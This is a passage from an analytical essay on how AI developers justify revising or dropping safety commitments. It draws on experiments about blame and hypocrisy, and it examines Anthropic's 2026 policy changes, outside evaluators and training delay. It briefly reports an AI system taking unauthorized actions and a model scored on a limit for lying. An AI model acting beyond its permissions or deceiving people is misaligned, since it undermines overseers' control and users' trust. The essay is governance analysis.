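The president had no opponents in that experiment. Robison (2021), in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, included opponents in three experiments with between 1,214 and 1,816 participants each. The politicians in these experiments had voted to cut school funding, voted to raise electricity prices, or changed position on a well-known issue. One was a real senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, who had moved from supporting gun rights to supporting gun control. She said she changed position because of what she had learned from meeting victims' families. Some participants also read a columnist who attributed the change to "political opportunism".

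Justifications on their own improved ratings in only two of the four cases, school funding and Gillibrand. When somebody suggested a selfish motive, ratings fell below the justification-only level in all four cases, and in three they fell below the ratings of politicians who had offered no justification. In the two experiments with invented politicians, the accusation canceled the effect of the justification even when it came from a political rival, whom participants had reason to distrust.

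AI developers nearly always face this kind of accusation, because relaxing a safety rule usually saves a company money or time, and critics can point that out without inside knowledge. The effect might be weaker for companies than for politicians, about whom people hold particular stereotypes, but people also stereotype large technology companies as greedy.

### How much a reason should count

A short calculation shows why some reasons persuade and others backfire. Let g be the chance, before anyone hears an explanation, that the company changed its promise in good faith. Let s be the chance that a company acting in good faith would give this particular reason, and t the chance that a company acting only for its own benefit would give it. After hearing the reason, a listener should put the chance of good faith at

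(g × s) / (g × s + (1 − g) × t)

Suppose g is 50%. If a company acting in good faith and a selfish one would each give the reason 90% of the time, the listener's estimate stays at 50%. If the selfish company would give it only 30% of the time, because a false version would soon be exposed, the chance of good faith rises to 75%. A weak reason can lower the chance, as the distant earthquake did. If a company acting in good faith would use such a reason 10% of the time and a selfish one 40%, the chance falls to 20%.

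Nobody can measure s and t for a real company, but three questions help in judging them:

- **Was the problem foreseeable when the company made the promise?** If it was, a company acting in good faith would probably have allowed for it at the time, so it is less likely to need this reason later.
- **Can outsiders check the reason?** If they can, a false reason is risky to give.
- **Does the reason serve the speaker?** A selfish company will happily give a reason that leads to more freedom or more revenue. It is much less likely to give one that costs it something.

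A reason can do badly on all three and still be true. It just shouldn't change many minds without other evidence.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. The original policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which aimed mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. It had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, and according to GovAI it never clearly defined ASL-4.

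Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. The table shows the main changes, drawn largely from GovAI's comparison of the texts.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if safeguards were not ready | Wording removed |
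| Protecting models from theft by state-level attackers | Anthropic's own commitment for a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
| Models that can automate AI research | A written case that risks were acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with a "strong argument" about risk recommended to the industry |
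| Radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | Covered, though cyber was only under assessment | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | A new category |
| Overall level of risk | One report on safeguards, in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Future safety work | Broad standards | A published roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

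Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguards that were more effective and cost about the same. The largest change is that Anthropic now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy it started with strict future requirements and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones.

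Outsiders will review a Risk Report only if the model is powerful enough to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, and Anthropic judges that it has removed a significant amount from the public version. Anthropic says that none of its models required review as of February, but that it was already running pilots.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for these changes, in its announcement and in the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, added others in a personal post. The next table shows how five of these reasons are coded and how the three questions apply to each.

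| Reason | Strategy | Foreseeable in 2023? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it serve Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Defeasibility | Partly | Partly, from published results | Yes |
| Governments have acted slowly | Defeasibility | Not reliably | Yes | Yes, but it also invites pressure to lobby for rules |
| One company can't meet the highest security standards alone | Defeasibility | Yes | Partly, from outside security research | Yes |
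| If Anthropic slowed down, less careful rivals would take the lead | Transcendence | Yes | Only in part | Yes, strongly |
| The old rules discouraged staff from finding that a model was dangerous | Transcendence | Probably | Hardly at all | The conclusion does, the admission doesn't |

The reason about testing is among the better ones because it identifies a specific problem that other researchers can examine. Anthropic wrote that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

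The security reason is weaker than it looks. In the same announcement, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, but it hadn't expected governments to do so little to help. In support, it cites a RAND report that calls the SL5 standard "currently not possible", but the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is RAND's Security Level 4, one step lower. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic couldn't have protected itself against state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing or slowing down almost as much. He may well be right, but the RAND quotation doesn't establish it.

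More basically, the first three reasons don't explain why Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause if safeguards weren't ready. Impossible security standards, slow governments and unclear tests all make a pause more likely or more damaging, but not impossible. To explain the change, Anthropic needs the argument about rivals. In the new policy, it argues that if it fell behind, it would lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

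That argument is a justification, and it was foreseeable. The 2023 policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. A footnote in a later version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Outsiders can see how capable rival models are, but not whether the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic came second. A company with no interest in safety would also want this conclusion, so the argument should persuade listeners very little.

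The new policy makes part of the argument testable, because Anthropic has now written that it will tighten its rules if its rivals do. If several competitors adopt stronger safeguards and Anthropic doesn't, critics will have good reason to think competition was never the real obstacle.

The argument about incentives is the most interesting, because it counts against Anthropic as well as for it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced an expensive pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. A company that only wanted to look good probably wouldn't volunteer that it faced this pressure, because doing so casts doubt on its earlier safety assessments.

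Anthropic could have kept the pause and still removed the temptation by giving the decision about thresholds to somebody outside the company. GovAI reports that Anthropic considers broader external review not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

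Anthropic gave no reason for some changes. GovAI notes that the new policy doesn't explain why it drops radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, and guesses that Anthropic now thinks these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The missing explanation for cyber operations looks odd in hindsight, because Anthropic later delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models until it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. If people are more likely to accept a change when they get an adequate reason, a company should give one for each important thing it removes.

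### Who accepted the reasons

GovAI's response is a small piece of evidence that giving reasons can work. Its researchers were "rather negative" at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive after studying the change closely. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding only a little to the risk. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause anyway, so they had less to lose than people who had believed the promise.

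Those people were harder to persuade. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them many times that the policy bound the company. Others had made career decisions with the promise in mind. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the condition that gave the policy its force. They argued that if the promise depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so in the main text. Mowshowitz concluded that version 3.0 contained no commitments at all. Critics also pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make, which is the kind of counter-explanation that hurt the politicians in Robison's experiments.

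Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that any change was bad. He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat it as fixed.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Karnofsky's reasons are about whether the new policy is better than the old one. Many critics wanted to know whether they could rely on Anthropic's next promise, and a good argument for changing the policy doesn't show that they can. It may even reduce their confidence, because changing circumstances and reckless competitors could justify dropping almost any future commitment. It also matters whether people attribute the change to a mistake or to bad faith, as the experiments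 with accused job candidates showed.

Timing helped Anthropic's case somewhat. It changed the policy before any model had forced it to pause, and Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds where the promise would become burdensome within two years, so the change wasn't made far in advance.

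Anthropic could also have made its reasons more believable by accepting new constraints in exchange for dropping the pause. GovAI suggested minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Both would be fairly easy to adopt, whatever competitors do. A company that had dropped the pause only because its competitors wouldn't pause too would have had little reason to refuse them.

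## The case that conduct counts for more than explanation

Supporters of a fourth view think the choice between an apology, a denial and a reason matters much less than supporters of the other three assume. A developer that plans to skip its next safety report can write the same apology as one that plans to publish it, but few companies would hold back a profitable model for two months unless they cared about the reason for doing so. Supporters of this view therefore think audiences should judge a developer by what it did and how much it was to blame, and they believe audiences mostly do.

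The view holds only if audiences respond more to blame than to wording and companies find it much easier to talk than to act. The evidence for the second claim is stronger.

### Blame and wording in 24 studies

The main evidence about audiences comes from research on SCCT, Coombs's theory of matching a company's response to the blame it faces. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. The more responsibility people assigned to an organisation, the worse its reputation tended to be (r = −.54). Matching the response to that responsibility had a weaker association with a better reputation (r = .23).

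A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things don't vary together. The minus sign here means people who blamed an organisation more thought worse of it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Blame therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation, and a well-matched response for about 5%.

Those percentages make wording look a little less useful than it is, though avoiding blame still helps a company much more. Suppose each correlation came from comparing two equal groups with normally distributed ratings. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the low-blame group would rate the organisation higher about 82% of the time. The person who had read a well-matched response would do so about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the response made no difference.

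The gap between the two numbers may also be smaller than it looks. Blame is the audience's judgement, and an excuse works by changing it. If a company persuades people that a supplier caused the problem, its reputation may recover through the −.54 link, although all it did was talk. People also usually report their blame and their opinion of the organisation in the same questionnaire, so someone who dislikes the company may give harsh answers to both. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study responses by assigning them at random. The .23 measures the benefit of following SCCT's advice, so another rule for choosing a response might do better.

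The results also varied with the design of the studies. Both correlations changed with the vignette, the short crisis story that participants read. The benefit of a matched response also depended on the type of crisis, how researchers measured reputation and whom they recruited. The true figure for a missing safety report could therefore be well above or below .23. All of the studies appeared years before the first AI safety frameworks.

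Coombs replied in the same journal issue with *Reflections on a meta-analysis*. He accepted that every theory has limits and welcomed the results as a way to find where SCCT works and where crisis managers have better options. He later advised dropping the excuse and giving only the base response when blame is low or moderate, which is consistent with a weak average effect.

### Penalties that look like repentance

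If actions are enough to restore trust, a company that accepts a penalty or submits to regulation should regain it whatever the company says. *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a university press summary, describes four experiments in the United States and Singapore in which Kurt Dirks, Peter Kim and two colleagues tested this. In two, participants played a money game with a virtual partner who at some point kept all the pair's earnings. The other two concerned a chief executive who broke a promise, much like Whitfield's, to share his staff's pay cut.

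The researchers compared apologies with what they called substantive responses, such as punishment, regulation and policies to prevent a repeat. The substantive responses worked only to the extent that they persuaded participants that the offender was truly repentant. In some cases, preventive measures, calls for regulation and promises of money did less to restore trust than a convincing apology alone. They did more when accompanied by a believable apology, especially if the offence seemed to result from incompetence.

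Kim's example was Anthony Weiner, the New York congressman who resigned over a sexting scandal. Kim thought the resignation would not restore any trust, because everybody could see that Weiner had been forced out. It would have helped far more if people had seen it as a punishment he chose for himself.

These experiments count against the simplest form of the view, that people count deeds and ignore words. People use a deed to judge the person who did it, and an explanation can change how they interpret the deed. A developer that lets in outside inspectors because a law requires it may get little credit, even though the inspectors make its models just as safe as they would if it had invited them voluntarily. A measure can therefore improve safety without earning much trust, and someone who cares mainly about safety should want the inspectors anyway.

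### Policies that never reach practice

Conduct can also mislead, since adopting a policy is a form of conduct. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it for show and carries on the work separately, which sociologists call decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap.

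Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework and sets up a committee to approve each release, but the committee always meets after the marketing department has announced its date. The company can truthfully say that the committee reviewed every model, and the people who wrote the framework may believe in it completely.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish the results of an audit, but doesn't require them to fix what the audit finds. Critics say companies can comply by publishing superficial results or by adding a human reviewer who changes nothing.

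Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) took a kinder view of the gap between words and practice in their essay on corporate social responsibility, *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. They argued that a company that announces ideals it has not yet reached may move towards them, because its staff and critics can hold it to what it said. They also argued that if companies' words always had to match their deeds, companies would learn to say less. The argument is theoretical, so it shows how talk might improve later conduct but not how often it does.

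xAI's framework fits either account. A model that xAI released after the dispute over its coding model came in just under the framework's limit on lying. Perhaps the limit changed how xAI trained that model, or perhaps the score was a coincidence. To tell aspiration from decoupling, outsiders would have to follow many companies until their promises fell due and see how many kept them.

### The 2020 climate targets

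Corporate climate targets allow this kind of check. They are the closest parallel to AI safety commitments, since companies mostly write them voluntarily, set a deadline, and can drop them without breaking a law. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets and another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

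Missing a target did companies little visible harm. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, in the tone of media coverage, in the companies' environmental ratings or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets had improved both media coverage and ratings, and most companies that missed their targets kept those benefits.

The study covered only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty. Its results still weaken the claim that audiences judge companies by their conduct, because audiences can't judge conduct they haven't been told about. When a target disappears and nobody asks about it, the company doesn't need to offer an apology, a denial or a reason.

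AI developers probably find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed than companies with emissions targets do. There are far fewer AI developers, and groups such as the Midas Project compare each release with the text of the developer's framework. But this scrutiny depends on a handful of people, and it works best for promises with a date and a public result. A developer could still quietly drop a promise about internal tests.

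### What companies do after AI causes harm

Three studies of AI incidents support the claim that companies talk more than they act, but none examined broken safety commitments or measured what audiences believed.

Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify what happened after each one, and its labels for actions matched human coders' 87% of the time. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51% of cases. A remedy, such as a fine or compensation, followed in 15%, and reform in 28%. The remedy and reform figures include action by anyone, and regulators imposed nearly all of the fines. The table separates what AI companies did themselves.

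| Action after the incident | Taken by anyone | Taken by an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Investigation | 33.7% | 6.8% |
| Removing content or recalling a product | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Changing the design of the AI system | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Changing a law or policy | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Compensation | 6.1% | 5.0% |
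| Ending a product or feature | 4.4% | 3.7% |

AI companies made statements more than four times as often as they changed a system's design, their most common response other than talking. The true gap may be narrower, because the database relies mainly on news reports. Journalists nearly always print a company's statement but may never hear about a fix made months later. Some incidents may also have needed no fix.

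Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a stricter definition and got an even bleaker result. They downloaded the AI Incident Database when it held 962 incidents. Under the database's rules, an official response is one in which a developer or user of an AI system openly acknowledges what happened. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% of these didn't meet that definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others quoted spokespeople who were answering a journalist and often blamed a supplier or a customer.

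Only five were official company responses. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and another was a report on a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could deny little in these cases. They promised to learn and improve, but didn't say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

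Xiao and colleagues counted quotes given to reporters as statements, which explains most of the difference between their 51% and these five. Companies usually answer when asked but rarely come forward first, even though an admission should help them most when they volunteer it.

Listed companies also have to describe their important risks to investors, in filings that carry legal liability for false statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each incident. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a revision that mentioned the particular product, technology or harm.

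Leaving an incident out of a filing isn't a breach, since companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, and one bad chatbot answer is trivial to a company the size of Alphabet. Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Allmendinger and colleagues give examples of companies that acted. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook after a $650 million legal settlement. In both cases the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press. If Dirks and colleagues are right, forced changes like these protect the public but do little to restore trust.

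The study leaves out companies that weren't publicly traded, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any publicly traded company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private until it went public in November 2026. Some of its statements about risk will now carry legal liability, so they should be more credible than the same words in a blog post.

### Anthropic's outside evaluators

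Anthropic has recently taken two steps that supporters of this view should welcome, and both are good tests of how far outsiders can judge a developer by its actions.

The first came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

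According to GovAI, Anthropic thought in February that broader outside review was not yet feasible. Seven months later, it was helping to build the capacity for such review. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

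In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started to receive this access. Anthropic said it relied on evaluators because it couldn't publish everything itself, as some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there were six evaluators and that the company had no veto over their conclusions.

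METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

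Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to take its word for much of the reasoning. This is still better than taking Anthropic's word, provided that METR is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published in September, argued that METR is not independent. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it gave METR.

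Anthropic has no veto, which answers part of this criticism, but it could still end the arrangement. Even so, inviting inspectors is some evidence against decoupling, because an organisation with a large gap between policy and practice would normally keep them out. The evidence would be stronger if METR published something that seriously embarrassed Anthropic and kept its access afterwards.

### The delay of November 2026

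The second step came on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the central passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, "by at least six weeks, from November to January", because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company could then meet. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

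News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with the delay to pretraining but also listed "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary practices. The difference is important for judging the company by its conduct, because outsiders can see whether a new model goes on sale but not when pretraining starts. A company that delays pretraining can also keep improving and selling the models it already has.

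Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, besides delaying the model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Lotz reported that the company would also try a 14-day wait before any model that "advances the frontier" is used in research on making future models more capable.

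| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access for METR's evaluators | Some control over what the public learns | METR's conclusions, and its list of evidence it couldn't discuss |
| Delaying pretraining | At least six weeks of work on its next model | Very little directly |
| Moving staff to safety and security | Well over 100 people's work on building models | Anthropic's own figures, unless staff contradict them |
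| The 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new leading model in capabilities research | Very little directly, though evaluators inside the company could check it |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubted that it would do much for safety. His group's model suggested that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait looked more useful, because it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects. These are uncertain forecasts from one group, which wants AI research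 paused as soon as possible. But they show why a step's effect on safety has to be judged separately from how much the company gives up to take it.

The financial cost is harder to see. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to hurt, or valued the added security. They may also have been reacting to something else, such as that weekend's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

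A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's evaluators are also well placed to find out whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November, if they ask and can publish the answer.

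The previous section's calculation for reasons also applies to actions. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is acting in good faith, that a company acting in good faith would announce this delay 60% of the time, and that a selfish company under similar pressure would do so 40% of the time. The announcement should then raise the listener's estimate of good faith only from 50% to 60%. Anthropic was under considerable pressure. A coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its debut.

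An earlier pause was easier to interpret because it came with conditions for ending it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. That pause followed incidents, so it looks less voluntary than the November delay. But in November Anthropic said only that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, which leaves the company to decide what counts as satisfied.

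The November delay is also relevant to the argument about rivals, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Nine months later, the company delayed its next model without making the delay depend on its rivals. Amodei hasn't contradicted himself, because he still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic could evidently delay by at least six weeks on its own despite the competition, and its critics can now ask why it couldn't have promised that much in February.

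Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers Anthropic's record of making sacrifices for safety mixed. Given that record, one six-week delay shouldn't persuade many people. Extending the delay would be better evidence, particularly if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waited until its security was ready.

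## Is a dropped safety commitment seen as a mistake or as bad faith?

The four views imply different responses depending on why people think a promise was broken. Suppose a developer releases a model without the outside test it had promised. If people believe a team forgot, the developer should apologise and run the test. If they believe executives skipped it to beat a rival, an apology confirms their suspicion, and the 2004 experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that a denial works better, at least until proof emerges. Giving reasons can only persuade people who still think the company might be sincere. People who no longer think it is honest will probably want it to give something up, for example by withdrawing the model, rather than just make a statement.

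A company may also drop a commitment because it honestly changed its mind, which is neither a mistake nor bad faith. Fritz argues in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that a genuine change of mind isn't hypocritical, because hypocrisy requires a double standard or some other vice as well as inconsistency. He uses the philosopher Macalester Bell's distinction between clear-eyed hypocrites, who only pretend to care about a rule, and exception-seeking hypocrites, who care about it but think their own breach is justified.

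Critics who say that a company promised to pause only to attract staff and goodwill are accusing it of clear-eyed hypocrisy. Nathan Calvin's suggestion that Anthropic would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct is closer to a charge of exception-seeking. Both accusations require the critic to guess at motives, because a sincere company and an insincere one could publish the same new policy.

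### Leaders who abandon a moral position

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, started from the idea that people hear a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a practical one. They ran 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants in total. In one, described in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018), nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some of the politicians gave a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides, read the new reason, and rated the politician again.

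According to Fritz, politicians who had started from a moral position looked significantly more hypocritical in 11 of the 15 studies, and the difference was in the same direction in the other four. They looked less effective in 5 of the 15 and attracted less support in 3 of the 5 studies that measured it. The average effect was modest. The evidence for a hypocrisy penalty is good, but the evidence for lost support is much weaker.

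Participants didn't find leaders who changed their position more courageous or more flexible, and even people who agreed with the new position mostly thought them hypocritical. Leaders still looked hypocritical when they appealed to the same value for both positions. For example, one had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice, then opposed it because justice means never risking an innocent life. Only a transformative event, such as time spent with a death row inmate, made a leader seem braver, and participants still criticised the hypocrisy. The pattern also held for business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system.

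AI developers have made promises on both moral and practical grounds. A promise never to release a model that could cause a catastrophe is a moral stance, while a promise to post documentation within a month sounds administrative. If Kreps and colleagues are right, people will judge a developer more harshly for dropping the moral promise, even if the replacement is better. The developer will also have gained more from making that promise in the first place. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first".

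Morality may not be the whole cause, however. *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (Kellogg Insight, 2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny and two colleagues in which people also judged a man more hypocritical for serving vanilla ice cream if he had been a diehard advocate of chocolate than if he had only mildly preferred it. The researchers concluded that people react to surprise, and that going against a moral position surprises them more because they expect such positions to last. When participants read about an invented culture that changed its moral beliefs all the time, they judged a member who went against a stated belief less harshly.

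That suggests a developer can protect itself by saying prominently, when it makes a promise, that the promise may change. A clause in the small print will offer little protection, because people can't adjust their expectations to something they haven't noticed. Anthropic had the right to revise its policy, for example, but the change of February 2026 still surprised people. Hedging can also backfire. Research on attitudes to honesty has found that people who openly allow for some lies can suffer more socially than people who condemn all lying and then lie, because the flexible stance signals a weaker commitment. A developer that writes "we may change this at any time" under every promise will avoid surprising people, but its promises may not reassure them.

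Fritz doubts these experiments show that leaders always look like hypocrites when they change their minds. In everyday life, people judge sincerity from a speaker's face, voice and behaviour over time, but the experiments mostly gave participants a few sentences of text. This criticism is fair for politicians, who are his subject. He sets business leaders aside because they work under different constraints. But a company usually announces a new safety policy in a few pages of text, without a face or voice, so the experiments may be a better guide to companies than to politicians, who appear in most of the scenarios.

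### When the promise comes first

People's judgement also depends on whether they learn about the promise or the contrary conduct first. In Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), participants thought a company more hypocritical if its statement about social responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it than if the statement came afterwards. Three earlier studies of individuals, about healthy living and safe sex, found the same effect and a likely reason for it. When somebody behaves badly and then announces a standard, observers tend to conclude that the person has changed.

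A developer that skips a report looks like a hypocrite if it had already adopted a reporting policy, but like a company that is learning if it adopts the policy afterwards, even though the public misses one report either way. Safety commitments nearly always come in the worse order, because the developer makes the promise before the test or report is due. A developer that never promised anything may be blamed least. In two experiments on climate hypocrisy with 962 participants, people blamed the same environmentally damaging act more if the person had spoken out for climate protection than if they had said nothing.

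These studies didn't include cases where a developer replaces a promise and then acts in line with the new text. People who first hear of the policy after the change will see words and conduct that match, but those who cared enough to read the old promise, and remember it, will see the inconsistency.

### Missed goals and hidden motives

Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish two ways people come to see a company as hypocritical, through deception and through mere inconsistency. Other scholars have predicted that audiences would punish deception more harshly, but Lewin and Warren (2024) tested this prediction in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* and did not confirm it.

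In their last experiment, 450 adults, mostly British, read about either Clorox, which the researchers presented as having an excellent reputation, or Monsanto, which they presented as having a very poor one. Everyone saw fictitious company charts showing four years of improving social performance. A third then read that *Forbes* had found no progress on the company's goals, another third read that the company had spent over $3 million lobbying against limits on carbon emissions, and the rest read nothing more. Both reports made the company look more hypocritical, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant.

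| Effect on perceived hypocrisy, compared with no report | Clorox | Monsanto |
|---|---|---|
| *Forbes* found no progress on its goals | +1.30 | +0.62 |
| *Forbes* found that it lobbied against its goals | +1.27 | +0.52 |

These figures are discouraging for a developer with a reputation for caution, because the better-regarded company lost about twice as much from either report. But the condition about missed goals did not cleanly test how people respond to honest failure. Participants had just seen the company's own charts showing improvement, so a report of no progress made it look as if the company had lied about its results, which is a reason to suspect bad faith.

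The researchers' first study comes closer to the case of a developer that admits a shortfall. In it, 338 people at an American university compared two situations. In one, a company reported progress and a news organisation reported decline, and in the other both reported decline. Participants clearly preferred the company that reported its own bad news, and many said it was honest or wasn't lying. So a missed goal by itself may do limited damage if the company reports it itself. The study didn't compare the honest company with one that had met its goals, and it can't show how much trust the admission saved.

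### When a machine made the error

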